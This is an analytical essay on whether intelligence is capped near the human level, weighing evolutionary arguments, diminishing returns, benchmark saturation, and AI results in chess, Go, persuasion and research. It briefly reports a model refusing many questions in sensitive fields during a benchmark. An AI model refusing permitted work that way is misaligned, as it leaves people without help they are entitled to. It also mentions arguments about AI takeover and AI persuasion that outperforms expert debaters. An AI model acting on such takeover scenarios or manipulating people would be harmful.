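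Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree with the blog post about the facts, following the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thought that people's intellectual skills are only weakly related. But Legg and Hutter report that psychologists widely accept that standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing, so the blog post is probably right about people's test scores. This needn't be true of machines, since a calculator's skill at arithmetic doesn't predict its skill with words.

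The correlations are also weaker evidence against trade-offs than the post suggests. Rich families tend to have bigger houses and bigger cars than poor families, even though any family that spends more on its car has less left for its house. Similarly, if some people's brains work better overall, abilities will be correlated across people even if they draw on the same limited space and energy within each brain.

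The post's other main objection to the limit argument is that trade-offs exist, but a machine could make different ones from a human brain. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, and they have to cope with a living body and with other people. A machine could give up abilities that matter only for these purposes and use the capacity for something else. The post doesn't estimate how much capacity that would free, and the saving might be smaller than it seems, because a machine that works with people would also need many of the same social skills.

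The post adds that a machine could switch between ways of thinking. If a good memory hinders creativity, as it may in people, a person can't temporarily weaken it. A program could load one set of skills for one task and another set for the next, just as a phone can run a chess program and then a map. The program would need storage and switching time for its range of skills, but it could still be excellent at each of them.

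### Trade-offs with a fixed budget

One version of Kelly and Hoel's claim holds up well, which is that a generalist usually can't match the best specialist with the same resources. Suppose there are ten separate abilities, and skill at each grows as the square root of the resources devoted to it.

| System | Total resources | Skill at its best ability | Skill at each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
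| Small specialist | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Small generalist | 100 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Large specialist | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Large generalist | 10,000 | 32 | 32 |

At either size, the specialist is about three times as good at its speciality as the generalist. But the large generalist beats the small specialist at that speciality, and it is ten times as good as the small generalist at everything. Kelly and Hoel's claim therefore implies a limit on what a mind can do with a given budget, but not on the budget itself, which can be far larger for a machine than for a brain.

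How far ahead the large generalist gets depends on the exponent. If skill grew only as resources to the power 0.1, a hundred times the resources would make it just 58% better than the small generalist. In that case machines might never get far beyond us, but the reason would be diminishing returns within each ability rather than competition between them. (The table also assumes that the ten abilities have nothing in common. If learning one helped with the others, generalists would do better than this.)

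Some trade-offs come from a learner's starting expectations rather than its size. Any learner must start with some, and expectations that help in one world will mislead it in another. AIXI's generality involves this trade-off. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that you wouldn't want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, because it starts out knowing nothing in particular about Earth. An ordinary self-driving system would drive better but do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

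That disadvantage shrinks as AIXI learns. *From AGI to ASI* says a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data as the specialised system. The specialised system might still do better on a narrow set of tasks, but AIXI would eventually outperform it as the set became broader.

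## Does the growth of human ability predict growth beyond it?

Humans are themselves an example of a generalist with a large budget. A human brain weighs a little over three times as much as a chimpanzee's, and people outdo chimpanzees at almost every mental task. If so small an increase in hardware came with so large a gain, another increase might take machines just as far beyond us. This is the growth argument, and it has four premises:

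1. Ability rose enormously during human evolution, while brains grew only a few times larger.
2. Changes in the brain caused most of that rise.
3. Gains of a similar size are still possible above the human level.
4. Artificial systems can make those gains.

The limit argument makes several of the same assumptions.

| Assumption | In the limit argument | In the growth argument |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern continues beyond the cases observed | Returns keep diminishing | Large gains keep coming |
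| Brain measurements track ability | Crowded wiring makes thinking worse | Larger, better organised brains made thinking better |
| The pattern carries over to machines | Machines meet the same limit | Machines can make the same gains |
| Where humans stand | Close to the top | Far below it |

The two arguments share the first three assumptions and conflict only on the fourth. Anyone who rejects Hofman's limit because computers have no neurons should therefore be just as wary of forecasts based on *Homo erectus*.

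### What the fossil record shows

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives the most detailed version of the growth argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. By his figures, brains grew about fourfold in five million years. If each improvement had been ten times harder to evolve than the one before, each step should have taken about ten times as long as the last. But about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, from *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us.

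Yudkowsky admits that these fossils are arbitrary markers and that nobody knows how much smarter each species was than the last. He relies instead on brain sizes, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, which he thinks changed at a steady or slightly rising pace.

He also has an argument from energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and spend the savings elsewhere. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth its cost. (In the same way, people who get more efficient light bulbs sometimes end up spending more on lighting.)

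This seems right for most of the period, but not for the last 100,000 years, when brains were no longer growing. Yudkowsky accepts that there has been no strong selection for larger brains very recently and that the returns from larger brains may have levelled off. He points out that those returns depend both on how much a larger brain improves thinking and on how much better thinking increases the number of offspring, which was one in the case of the mathematician John von Neumann, his example of extreme intelligence.

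Natural selection might have worked much harder on brains in later periods, which would hide a growing difficulty. Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. If a mutation raises its carriers' expected number of offspring by a fraction s, its chance of spreading to the whole population is about 2s, and it takes about

2 ln(N)/s

generations to do so, where N is the size of the population. The table assumes a population of 100,000 and 25 years per generation.

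| Advantage s | Chance of spreading | Time to spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 58,000 years |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 580,000 years |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 5.8 million years |

Mutations in the bottom row would need more than five million years. The effect of improvements on survival and reproduction therefore can't have become very small, or evolution would have nearly stopped.

However, the formula counts offspring, which are a poor measure of thinking. If people prefer the cleverest partner available, someone only slightly cleverer than the rest can have many more children. In that case, which Yudkowsky mentions himself, the gains in thinking could shrink while the reward in offspring stayed large.

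He also expects that other species would have nearly caught up with us if the returns to intelligence had diminished. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has taken over the "poison niche". But humans did have close competitors, including Neanderthals, who died out. The absence of rivals today may be due more to their extinction than to the returns to intelligence.

Yudkowsky's firmest conclusion is that large gains in ability don't always require exponentially more hardware, since going from *Australopithecus* to modern humans didn't take a hundredfold increase in brain size. He thinks most of the improvement came from better organisation, because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly and would have produced modern humans much sooner if a bigger brain were enough. If he's right, we can learn little from human evolution about what happens when a fixed design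 gets bigger.

It also describes what was hard to evolve, which may not be hard to engineer. Freely rotating wheels are very rare in living things, because a partly evolved wheel would be useless to an animal, but engineers make them easily. Yudkowsky expects most such differences to favour engineers, who can plan several steps ahead.

### Variation, speed and thresholds

Joseph Carlsmith relies less on history. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he argues that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit, partly because ability varies so much among people and between species. He also notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor can run about two billion cycles in that time, roughly ten million times as many.

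The variation among people only weakly supports Yudkowsky's conclusion. In his MIRI reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, he compares people to cars of the same make and model, with slightly different sizes and ornaments, to argue that the cleverest person doesn't mark the limit of intelligence. But if people are that alike, their differences also can't show that the limit is far away. Species differ much more, though every other species we can compare ourselves with is less intelligent than we are.

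Carlsmith's comparison of brain and computer parts is better evidence, because it doesn't require any trend to continue. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, develops it into a speed calculation in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, and the calculation assumes that neurons can fire at most 100 times a second. Even if imitating one neural pulse took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person and do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.

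The figure of 1,000 is an assumption. According to the website, scientists don't agree on how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron's decision to fire. Even if the assumption is wrong by a factor of a hundred, a machine could still be 100 times faster than we are. But speed alone wouldn't let it solve a problem that no amount of human thinking can solve.

The website adds that small advantages can have large effects, and gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example, though it acknowledges that they had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered. The example therefore suggests that technology and organisation can matter a great deal without any difference in intelligence. Conversely, Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

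Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, expects larger brains to bring new kinds of ability. He estimates that a cat has about 100 million neurons. Humans have about a thousand times as many and, unlike cats, have a language in which words combine into sentences. He asks what another thousandfold increase might make possible, and notes that artificial networks seem to have passed a series of thresholds as they grew.

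Wolfram bases his answer on *computational irreducibility*, the principle that many processes have no shortcut, so the only way to learn their outcome is to run every step. Even these processes contain regularities that make some things quick to predict, and Wolfram thinks brains work by finding them. A larger brain could hold more of these regularities in mind at once. Human languages have about 30,000 common words each, and a larger brain might handle millions, with single words for ideas that we need whole phrases to express. It might also build longer chains of abstract concepts and control machines with too many moving parts for us to manage.

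These are reasonable guesses, but the threshold for language can't depend on neuron count alone, since elephants have about three times as many neurons as we do. Wolfram wonders whether cats and dogs lack language partly because they lack the means to speak. He also expects some limits to remain even with more neurons. No finite brain could master every regularity, and a mind that followed several branching lines of thought at once would need a different architecture.

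### The proportionality thesis

Natural selection improved our ancestors, whereas many forecasts of superhuman AI assume that each generation of machines will design the next. How far that process goes depends on how much better machines get at design as they become more intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself.

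The table shows what happens if the first gain is 10% and later gains stay the same or shrink. It assumes that intelligence has a proper unit and gives each result as a multiple of the starting level.

| Each gain compared with the previous one | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.6 | 117 | No ceiling |
| 1% smaller | 2.5 | 45 | About 17,000 |
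| 10% smaller | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Machines could get far ahead of us even if the thesis isn't exactly true. If each gain is 1% smaller than the last, growth has a very high ceiling. If each is 10% smaller, growth almost stops before intelligence has tripled. After ten generations, the first two rows are nearly identical.

The growth argument depends on something like this thesis even if people do all the designing. It still assumes that design gets harder slowly enough for people to keep making worthwhile gains after machines pass the human level. We can't test this assumption against the fossil record, because our ancestors didn't design their descendants.

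Chalmers cites the computer pioneer Alan Turing as evidence. He argues that a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person let Turing design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. This example can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement.

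Thorstad also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. If we judge design ability by results, the gap between Turing and an average person was probably large, so the example doesn't show that a small difference had a big effect. Both objections seem correct, and they leave the thesis without good evidence, though they don't show that it is false.

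### Can a mind outgrow its surroundings?

In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet objects that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for long, and says that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence: "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." If surroundings are the limit on intelligence, improving the brain alone will achieve little. He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have correspondingly exceptional power over the world.

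Yudkowsky agrees that every mind needs experience, but says we can't infer from this how much it needs. An AI might learn to use an octopus's body in three days. Children always grew up around other people, so evolution didn't select for brains that could develop without them. Engineers may be able to build minds that don't need other people to develop. Human Go players learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger opponents, but AlphaGo Zero became far better than any human player after playing against itself for three days.

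Go is an especially favourable example because its rules are fully known, so a program can generate its own experience and check who won. But a program can't find out whether a drug works until someone tests it. Chollet's objection is therefore stronger for medicine than for mathematics. It is also weaker for a machine that starts out with humanity's books and records, because that machine has knowledge that a person growing up in the jungle would lack.

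Yudkowsky replies that no exceptional person has had a brain 100 times the normal size or 10,000 times as fast. He also asks why the same reasoning wouldn't show that humans can't do much more than chimpanzees, since the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets either. The chimpanzee comparison is a good test for any argument that intelligence must stop at our level, but it assumes that people can build rockets mainly because they have better brains than chimpanzees.

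### Is culture the real difference?

Carlsmith, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, notes that a human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. On this view, people achieve so much because they learn from one another and each generation keeps most of what the last one knew.

In a simple model of how large this effect could be, each generation makes one unit of discoveries and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows.

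| Share passed on | Knowledge the group eventually has |
|---|---|
| None | 1 unit |
| 50% | 2 units |
| 90% | 10 units |
| 99% | 100 units |

The last group ends up with 100 times the knowledge of the first, although its members are no better at making discoveries. The timing of human progress also fits the cultural explanation. Farming, writing, science and space travel all appeared after brains had stopped growing, which means that much of the enormous rise described in the growth argument's first premise can't have come from larger brains. Yudkowsky cites a study that suggests genetic change sped up after farming began, but he attributes much of that change to things like digesting milk and wheat.

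He takes the cultural explanation seriously because it could mean that the largest gain has already happened. If learning to share knowledge was a threshold, nobody can cross it a second time. Going from no sharing to a little might have mattered far more than going from a little to perfect sharing would.

Yudkowsky replies that sharing knowledge works only if someone can understand it. He doubts that chimpanzees would learn linear algebra in a million years, even if they could transfer skills directly between brains. He also asks why the printing press made such a difference if speech and writing had already brought most of the benefit. He suspects that we are only a little way past the threshold, because people still share knowledge slowly and imperfectly. In the model, going from 90% to 99% multiplies knowledge by ten, a bigger gain than any earlier step.

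There might also be a threshold of generality, beyond which a mind can understand anything that any mind can. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, humans have passed it. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing, since many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With enough time and paper, such a person could carry out by hand every step of a program that understood linear algebra and still not understand the subject.

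Nobody knows how much of the rise in human ability came from brains and how much from culture, because each made the other more useful. The cultural explanation weakens the second premise, that changes in the brain caused most of the rise. It therefore also weakens any estimate of what another increase in brain size would do. But it suggests another way machines could surpass people. A program can copy everything it has learned to another machine, so AI systems could gain from sharing knowledge even if none of them was much cleverer than a person.

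### Do ideas run out?

Thorstad mainly argues against the *singularity hypothesis*, the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more money and people into the research.

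Yudkowsky would object that human researchers did that work throughout. If computers did the research, each better chip would also speed up the researchers. Thorstad answers that replacing the researchers doesn't put fish back in the pond. Both points can be true at once, as a formula from Bostrom makes clear:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty.

If difficulty rises 18-fold and effort does too, the rate of progress stays the same. Progress speeds up only if better machines add effort faster than the remaining problems get harder, and we can't tell from the history of chips whether they will. Thorstad finds Bostrom's reasons for expecting low difficulty too weak. For example, training a system on more text will help for a while, but that doesn't mean improvement will continue through many orders of magnitude.

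Bottlenecks could also slow progress. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time become instantaneous and the rest take as long as before, the process is only ten times faster. Yudkowsky guesses that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up their progress by a factor of 50. By the same arithmetic, that would mean only about 2% of their work can't be sped up. If 10% couldn't be, their progress would be just under ten times faster.

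Thorstad's evidence about computing power is harder to interpret. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. But the survey measured performance in chess and Go by Elo rating. A 400-point lead in Elo corresponds to an expected score of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead to about a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that had grown exponentially. METR later provided one, its time horizons, though these have problems of their own.

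His warning against extrapolating from rapid growth is better supported. In 1960, researchers fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that population would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

None of this implies a limit near the human level. Thorstad is willing to assume that machines will approach human intelligence, and he says that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder small advances beyond current knowledge. His objections are strong against the prediction of an intelligence explosion within months, but much weaker against the prediction that machines will pass us and keep improving slowly.

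### How much better could an expert be?

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) tries to estimate how far ability could grow beyond the human level, using research on human experts. According to this research, experts usually decide without comparing many options. A firefighter recognises a familiar kind of fire and knows at once what to do. In an unfamiliar situation, she imagines the result of an action, such as attaching a rescue harness in a particular place. Experts therefore need a large stock of patterns and the ability to simulate actions in their heads.

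Sotala thinks machines could exceed people at both. Mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps, possibly because working memory is so small, whereas computer models can have thousands of variables. A machine could also investigate several parts of a question at once and combine the results. (Adding memory chips wouldn't be enough, because working memory in people may depend on how well they ignore what is irrelevant.)

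His best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament on world events. Its scoring rule gives 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.5 for saying 50% every time. In the first year, the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. The best were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away, apparently without considering vastly more factors. So most people predicted much less accurately than is possible, and modest improvements in method had large effects.

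The other evidence comes from a long-running US study of exceptionally able young people. It compared the top and bottom quarters of those who scored in the top 1% on tests.

| Group | Earned a doctorate | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 1% | 1% |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 3.8% |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | not given | 19% |

Higher ability was still associated with greater achievement at the very top of the human range, with no sign of a plateau. But better schools or more encouragement may explain some of the difference, and the table can't show what happens above the best human scores.

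Some fields also give experts little to learn from. Weather forecasters become skilled because they soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts often never find out, and in one large study, experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Sotala thinks machines could find patterns in some fields that now seem unpredictable, as meteorologists did with the weather, but they can't do this where no pattern exists.

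He expects sharply diminishing returns at some point but doesn't claim to know where. He places that point above us because brain size depends on things like the birth canal and the food supply, which have no obvious connection with where intelligence stops being useful. This is plausible, but it doesn't tell us how far above us the point is. He also concludes that an AI could plausibly take over within days or weeks, mainly because he found no way to establish a minimum time. The research on experts can't establish one either, because it measures how well people perform, not how quickly a machine could overtake them.

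## What do AI results so far say about a limit near the human level?

In a few fields, machines have already passed the best people, so we can check whether their progress slowed at that point. These cases are useful because we can't learn what lies above the best expert by studying human experts.

If some shared constraint stops every cognitive system near the human level, AI should improve quickly while it is worse than people, then slow down at about the level of the best humans. This should happen in fields as different as chess, mathematics and persuasion, and machines with different designs should slow down at about the same level.

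If human limits come from our neurons, the size of our skulls and our short lives, machines should pass the best people with no unusual slowdown near the human level. Walsh notes that machine learning programs often stop improving on a task, and no amount of tuning helps. Machines would still reach such limits, but at widely varying levels, some far below human performance and some far above it.

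A machine that was only slightly better than every person would still be consistent with a limit near the human level. We can judge whether a machine has gone well beyond people by comparing its lead over the best people with the best people's lead over ordinary people.

### Why scores stop rising

Some tasks have a limit. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no machine can do better, because two careful players always draw. Tests have limits too, such as the maximum score of 100% on the cup test for primates. A system has a limit of its own if better results are possible and the test could record them, but the system never achieves them. The limit argument holds only if systems with unrelated designs have limits of their own at about the same level.

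A test can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose each generation of a model gains one unit of ability a, and its score on a test of difficulty d is

score = 1/(1 + e^(d − a)).

| Generation | Ability | Easier test (d = 3) | Harder test (d = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 7 | 7 | 98% | 50% |

Between the fifth and seventh generations, the score rises by 10 points on the easier test and by 38 on the harder one. Someone who saw only the easier test's scores would think progress had nearly stopped.

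### Chess and Go

Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2,882 is the highest any person has reached. By Howey's account, the ratings of chess programs only began to rise more slowly somewhere above 3,500. A lead of 618 points corresponds to an expected score of 97%. It puts the programs as far above Carlsen as Carlsen is above a strong amateur with a rating of about 2,260. (People and programs mostly play in separate pools, so the comparison is rough.)

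The game itself probably explains much of the slowdown. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, and the best programs usually draw with one another. A program that wins one game in ten against its rival and draws the rest scores 55%, which puts it only 35 rating points ahead. When play is nearly perfect, even an unbeatable program can't build a large lead, so ratings have to flatten.

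Go programs overtook the best human players even faster. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) compares four versions of DeepMind's program on one scale.

| Program | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016 |
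| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

AlphaGo's rating rose by about 120 points a month between the first two matches and about 110 a month over the next ten months. The program passed the best human players sometime in this period, and its rate of improvement barely changed. The last gain was smaller, at 327 points, but it started from a rating more than 1,000 points above that of the version that beat Lee Sedol.

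People hadn't reached their own limit at board games either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier research in which people improved after exposure to programs that surpass the best players.

These results rule out a limit that stops every system near the human level at every task. But board games suit machines unusually well, so a limit could still apply to open-ended thinking alone.

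### Newer tests of general ability

Language models attempt a much wider range of tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many *benchmarks*, or standard tests, into one scale for comparing models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, which is higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted.

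These values may not be exactly comparable, because Epoch has changed its statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Still, they show no sign of a slowdown. The index compares models with one another and not with people, so we can't use it to tell when a model passed the human level.

In July 2025, when Epoch released FrontierMath Tier 4, its set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved. Scores will now stop rising even if models keep improving, because there are no unsolved problems left.

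ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games that a player has to work out without instructions. The best score was 0.5% in March 2026 and 30% in July. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra in two set-ups:

- In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, it scored 62.7%. Only this figure is comparable with the earlier ones.
- In a set-up with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view, it scored 99.9%.

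Changing the software around the model therefore raised its score by 37 points. If scores had stuck at 62.7%, people might have mistaken a limit of that software for a limit of the model. ARC-AGI-3 also can't show whether a system has surpassed people, because people can solve every game in it. Scores would level off near the human level even if ability kept rising.

According to the University of Sydney (2026), nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and the organisers rejected any question that a leading AI model could already answer. Low early scores were therefore inevitable. This selection also explains part of the later gains, because a new model that was no better but made different mistakes would score higher. Claude Fable 5 scored 53%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives 74.2% for Fable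 5.2, but that is the maker's own figure and the model could use tools.

Low scores can also have little to do with ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused many questions in sensitive fields. On a test of graduate-level science, it scored 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures, and 93% when another model answered the questions Fable 5 had refused.

### Are benchmarks approaching an asymptote?

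In 2025, Arle proposed that intelligence has an *asymptote*, a level it can approach but never pass, and that AI benchmark results are approaching it.

Scores have certainly bunched up on many tests. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks for language models and found that 29 were highly *saturated*, meaning that they no longer separated the best models reliably. They calculated a saturation index between 0 and 1:

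S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them, a measure of how large a gap chance alone could produce. For a test with n questions,

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/√n).

The formula uses √n instead of n so that the number of questions doesn't dominate the result. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. The table applies the formula to three invented tests.

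| Questions | Best score | Fifth-best score | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 92% | 88% | 0.84 |
| 400 | 52% | 48% | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 88% | 0.41 |

The second test has the highest index, although even the best model gets almost half the questions wrong. The third has the same scores as the first but counts as only moderately saturated, because it has more questions. So the index measures how tightly the leading models cluster, which may have little to do with how close they are to a ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and use the word *stagnation* for models that cluster below a test's ceiling. They add that new methods, such as step-by-step reasoning, can spread the scores out again.

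After models reach the human level on a test, it may still separate better models from worse ones, in which case it isn't saturated. Tests over five years old were saturated somewhat more often than those from the last two years (55% compared with 43%), but this difference could be due to chance.

On FrontierMath Tier 4, a harder test, the best score rose from about 5% to nearly 98% in 14 months. If current results were nearing the limit of intelligence, as Arle claims, the leading models would stay bunched together on harder tests, and their scores would stop improving at that limit. Intelligence may still have a limit somewhere higher, but saturated benchmarks are poor evidence that AI is close to it.

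Shukla's curve has a similar weakness. He treats a score of 90% on one multiple-choice test as a stand-in for human-level AI, and he anchors the curve to the results of just two models. He notes that earlier models with better designs or data lie above the curve.

### Can AI out-persuade the best human persuaders?

Thousands of years of practice have made some people very good at persuasion, but no one has reached a perfect score. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

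In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of persuaders shifted participants' opinions compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
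|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped to choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They were 3.6 points more persuasive than random members of the public. AI was more persuasive than the debaters by a larger margin, 4.6 points.

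Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

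One result fits the limit argument better. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This could mean no person or AI can persuade much better than an expert in so few words. But the researchers had told the AI to persuade by giving information, which suits long messages, so it might do better with a strategy meant for short ones.

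Even if there is a limit on how persuasive 50 words can be, a machine can get around it by typing 294 words in a second, which no person can do. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. The unrestricted AI's advantage seems to have come from not sharing the human limit on speed.

The study is weaker evidence about intelligence in general. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so an AI can win people over without reasoning well. Months later, the opinion change caused by the AI had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the change caused by the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The conversations were only in text and between strangers, and a trusted friend or an experienced negotiator might do better.

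### Research that the experts rejected

AI did much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an *agent*, here a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that could run programs and search the web. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded each agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

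They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but showed poor judgment about what to investigate. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas after small tests within the first ten hours, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

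This is strong evidence that these agents were worse than good researchers, though it comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. It is weaker evidence of a limit near the human level. We could conclude that there was one only if later models improved until they were about as good as the researchers and then stopped improving. Results from a single generation of models can't establish that, and these agents were still well below the researchers' level.

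Other AI systems have had papers accepted through blind peer review, but Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. A developer can submit many papers and report only the ones accepted, and the reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

A lack of good measurements could also hide a slowdown. METR warned in May 2026 that its time horizon estimates are unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that point. If progress on longer tasks had since slowed sharply or sped up, METR's chart wouldn't reliably show it.

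### Does human text hold models back?

If most writers make the same mistake, a language model gets a lower loss by predicting the mistake than by correcting it. Models trained only on human text might therefore improve more slowly as they near human performance on many tasks, whatever their design. We would expect the same slowdown from a limit on all cognitive systems, but here the cause would be the training data.

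Silver and colleagues trained one Go network to predict the moves of human experts and another of the same design by having it play against itself. The first was better at predicting human moves, but the second played better within 24 hours of training. Imitating people had held the first network back, since a network of the same design became stronger by learning from its own games.

Even imitation doesn't have to stop at the level of the people imitated. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The most common answer will be right about 98% of the time, so a model that learned to give it would beat every one of them. (Real people often share the same misconceptions, which would make the gain smaller.)

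If human text is what slows models down, they should do best where a program can check their answers, because there they can learn from success instead of imitation. Recent results partly fit this. In November 2026, thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Because a person took part, we can't credit the proof to AI alone. The same newsletter describes AI as still "remarkably bad" at writing, where no program can reliably check quality.

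Research may fall in between. The AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised in the two papers, so the AI reviewers' judgments might be useful for training better agents. But because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

### What would count as evidence?

Scaling laws could help decide between the two hypotheses. If very different designs had the same exponents even when they learned from different data, and all levelled off at the human level, that would be evidence for a limit that applies to every system.

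Researchers also need tests on which an AI could score higher than the best people. *SuperARC* proposes an open-ended test whose problems become steadily more complex and don't depend on human questions and expected answers.

| Observation | A limit near the human level for every system | Limits specific to brains | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows at the level of the best people on many unrelated tasks | Supports it, if human text isn't the cause | Undermines it, if human text isn't the cause | Chess and Go programs kept improving well past that level |
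| AI's lead over the best people is larger than their lead over ordinary people | Undermines it | Supports it | True of opinion change in text conversations |
| Different designs with different training data share an exponent and level off at the human level | Supports it | Undermines it | Nobody has shown this, and exponents varied between tasks in the simulated animals |
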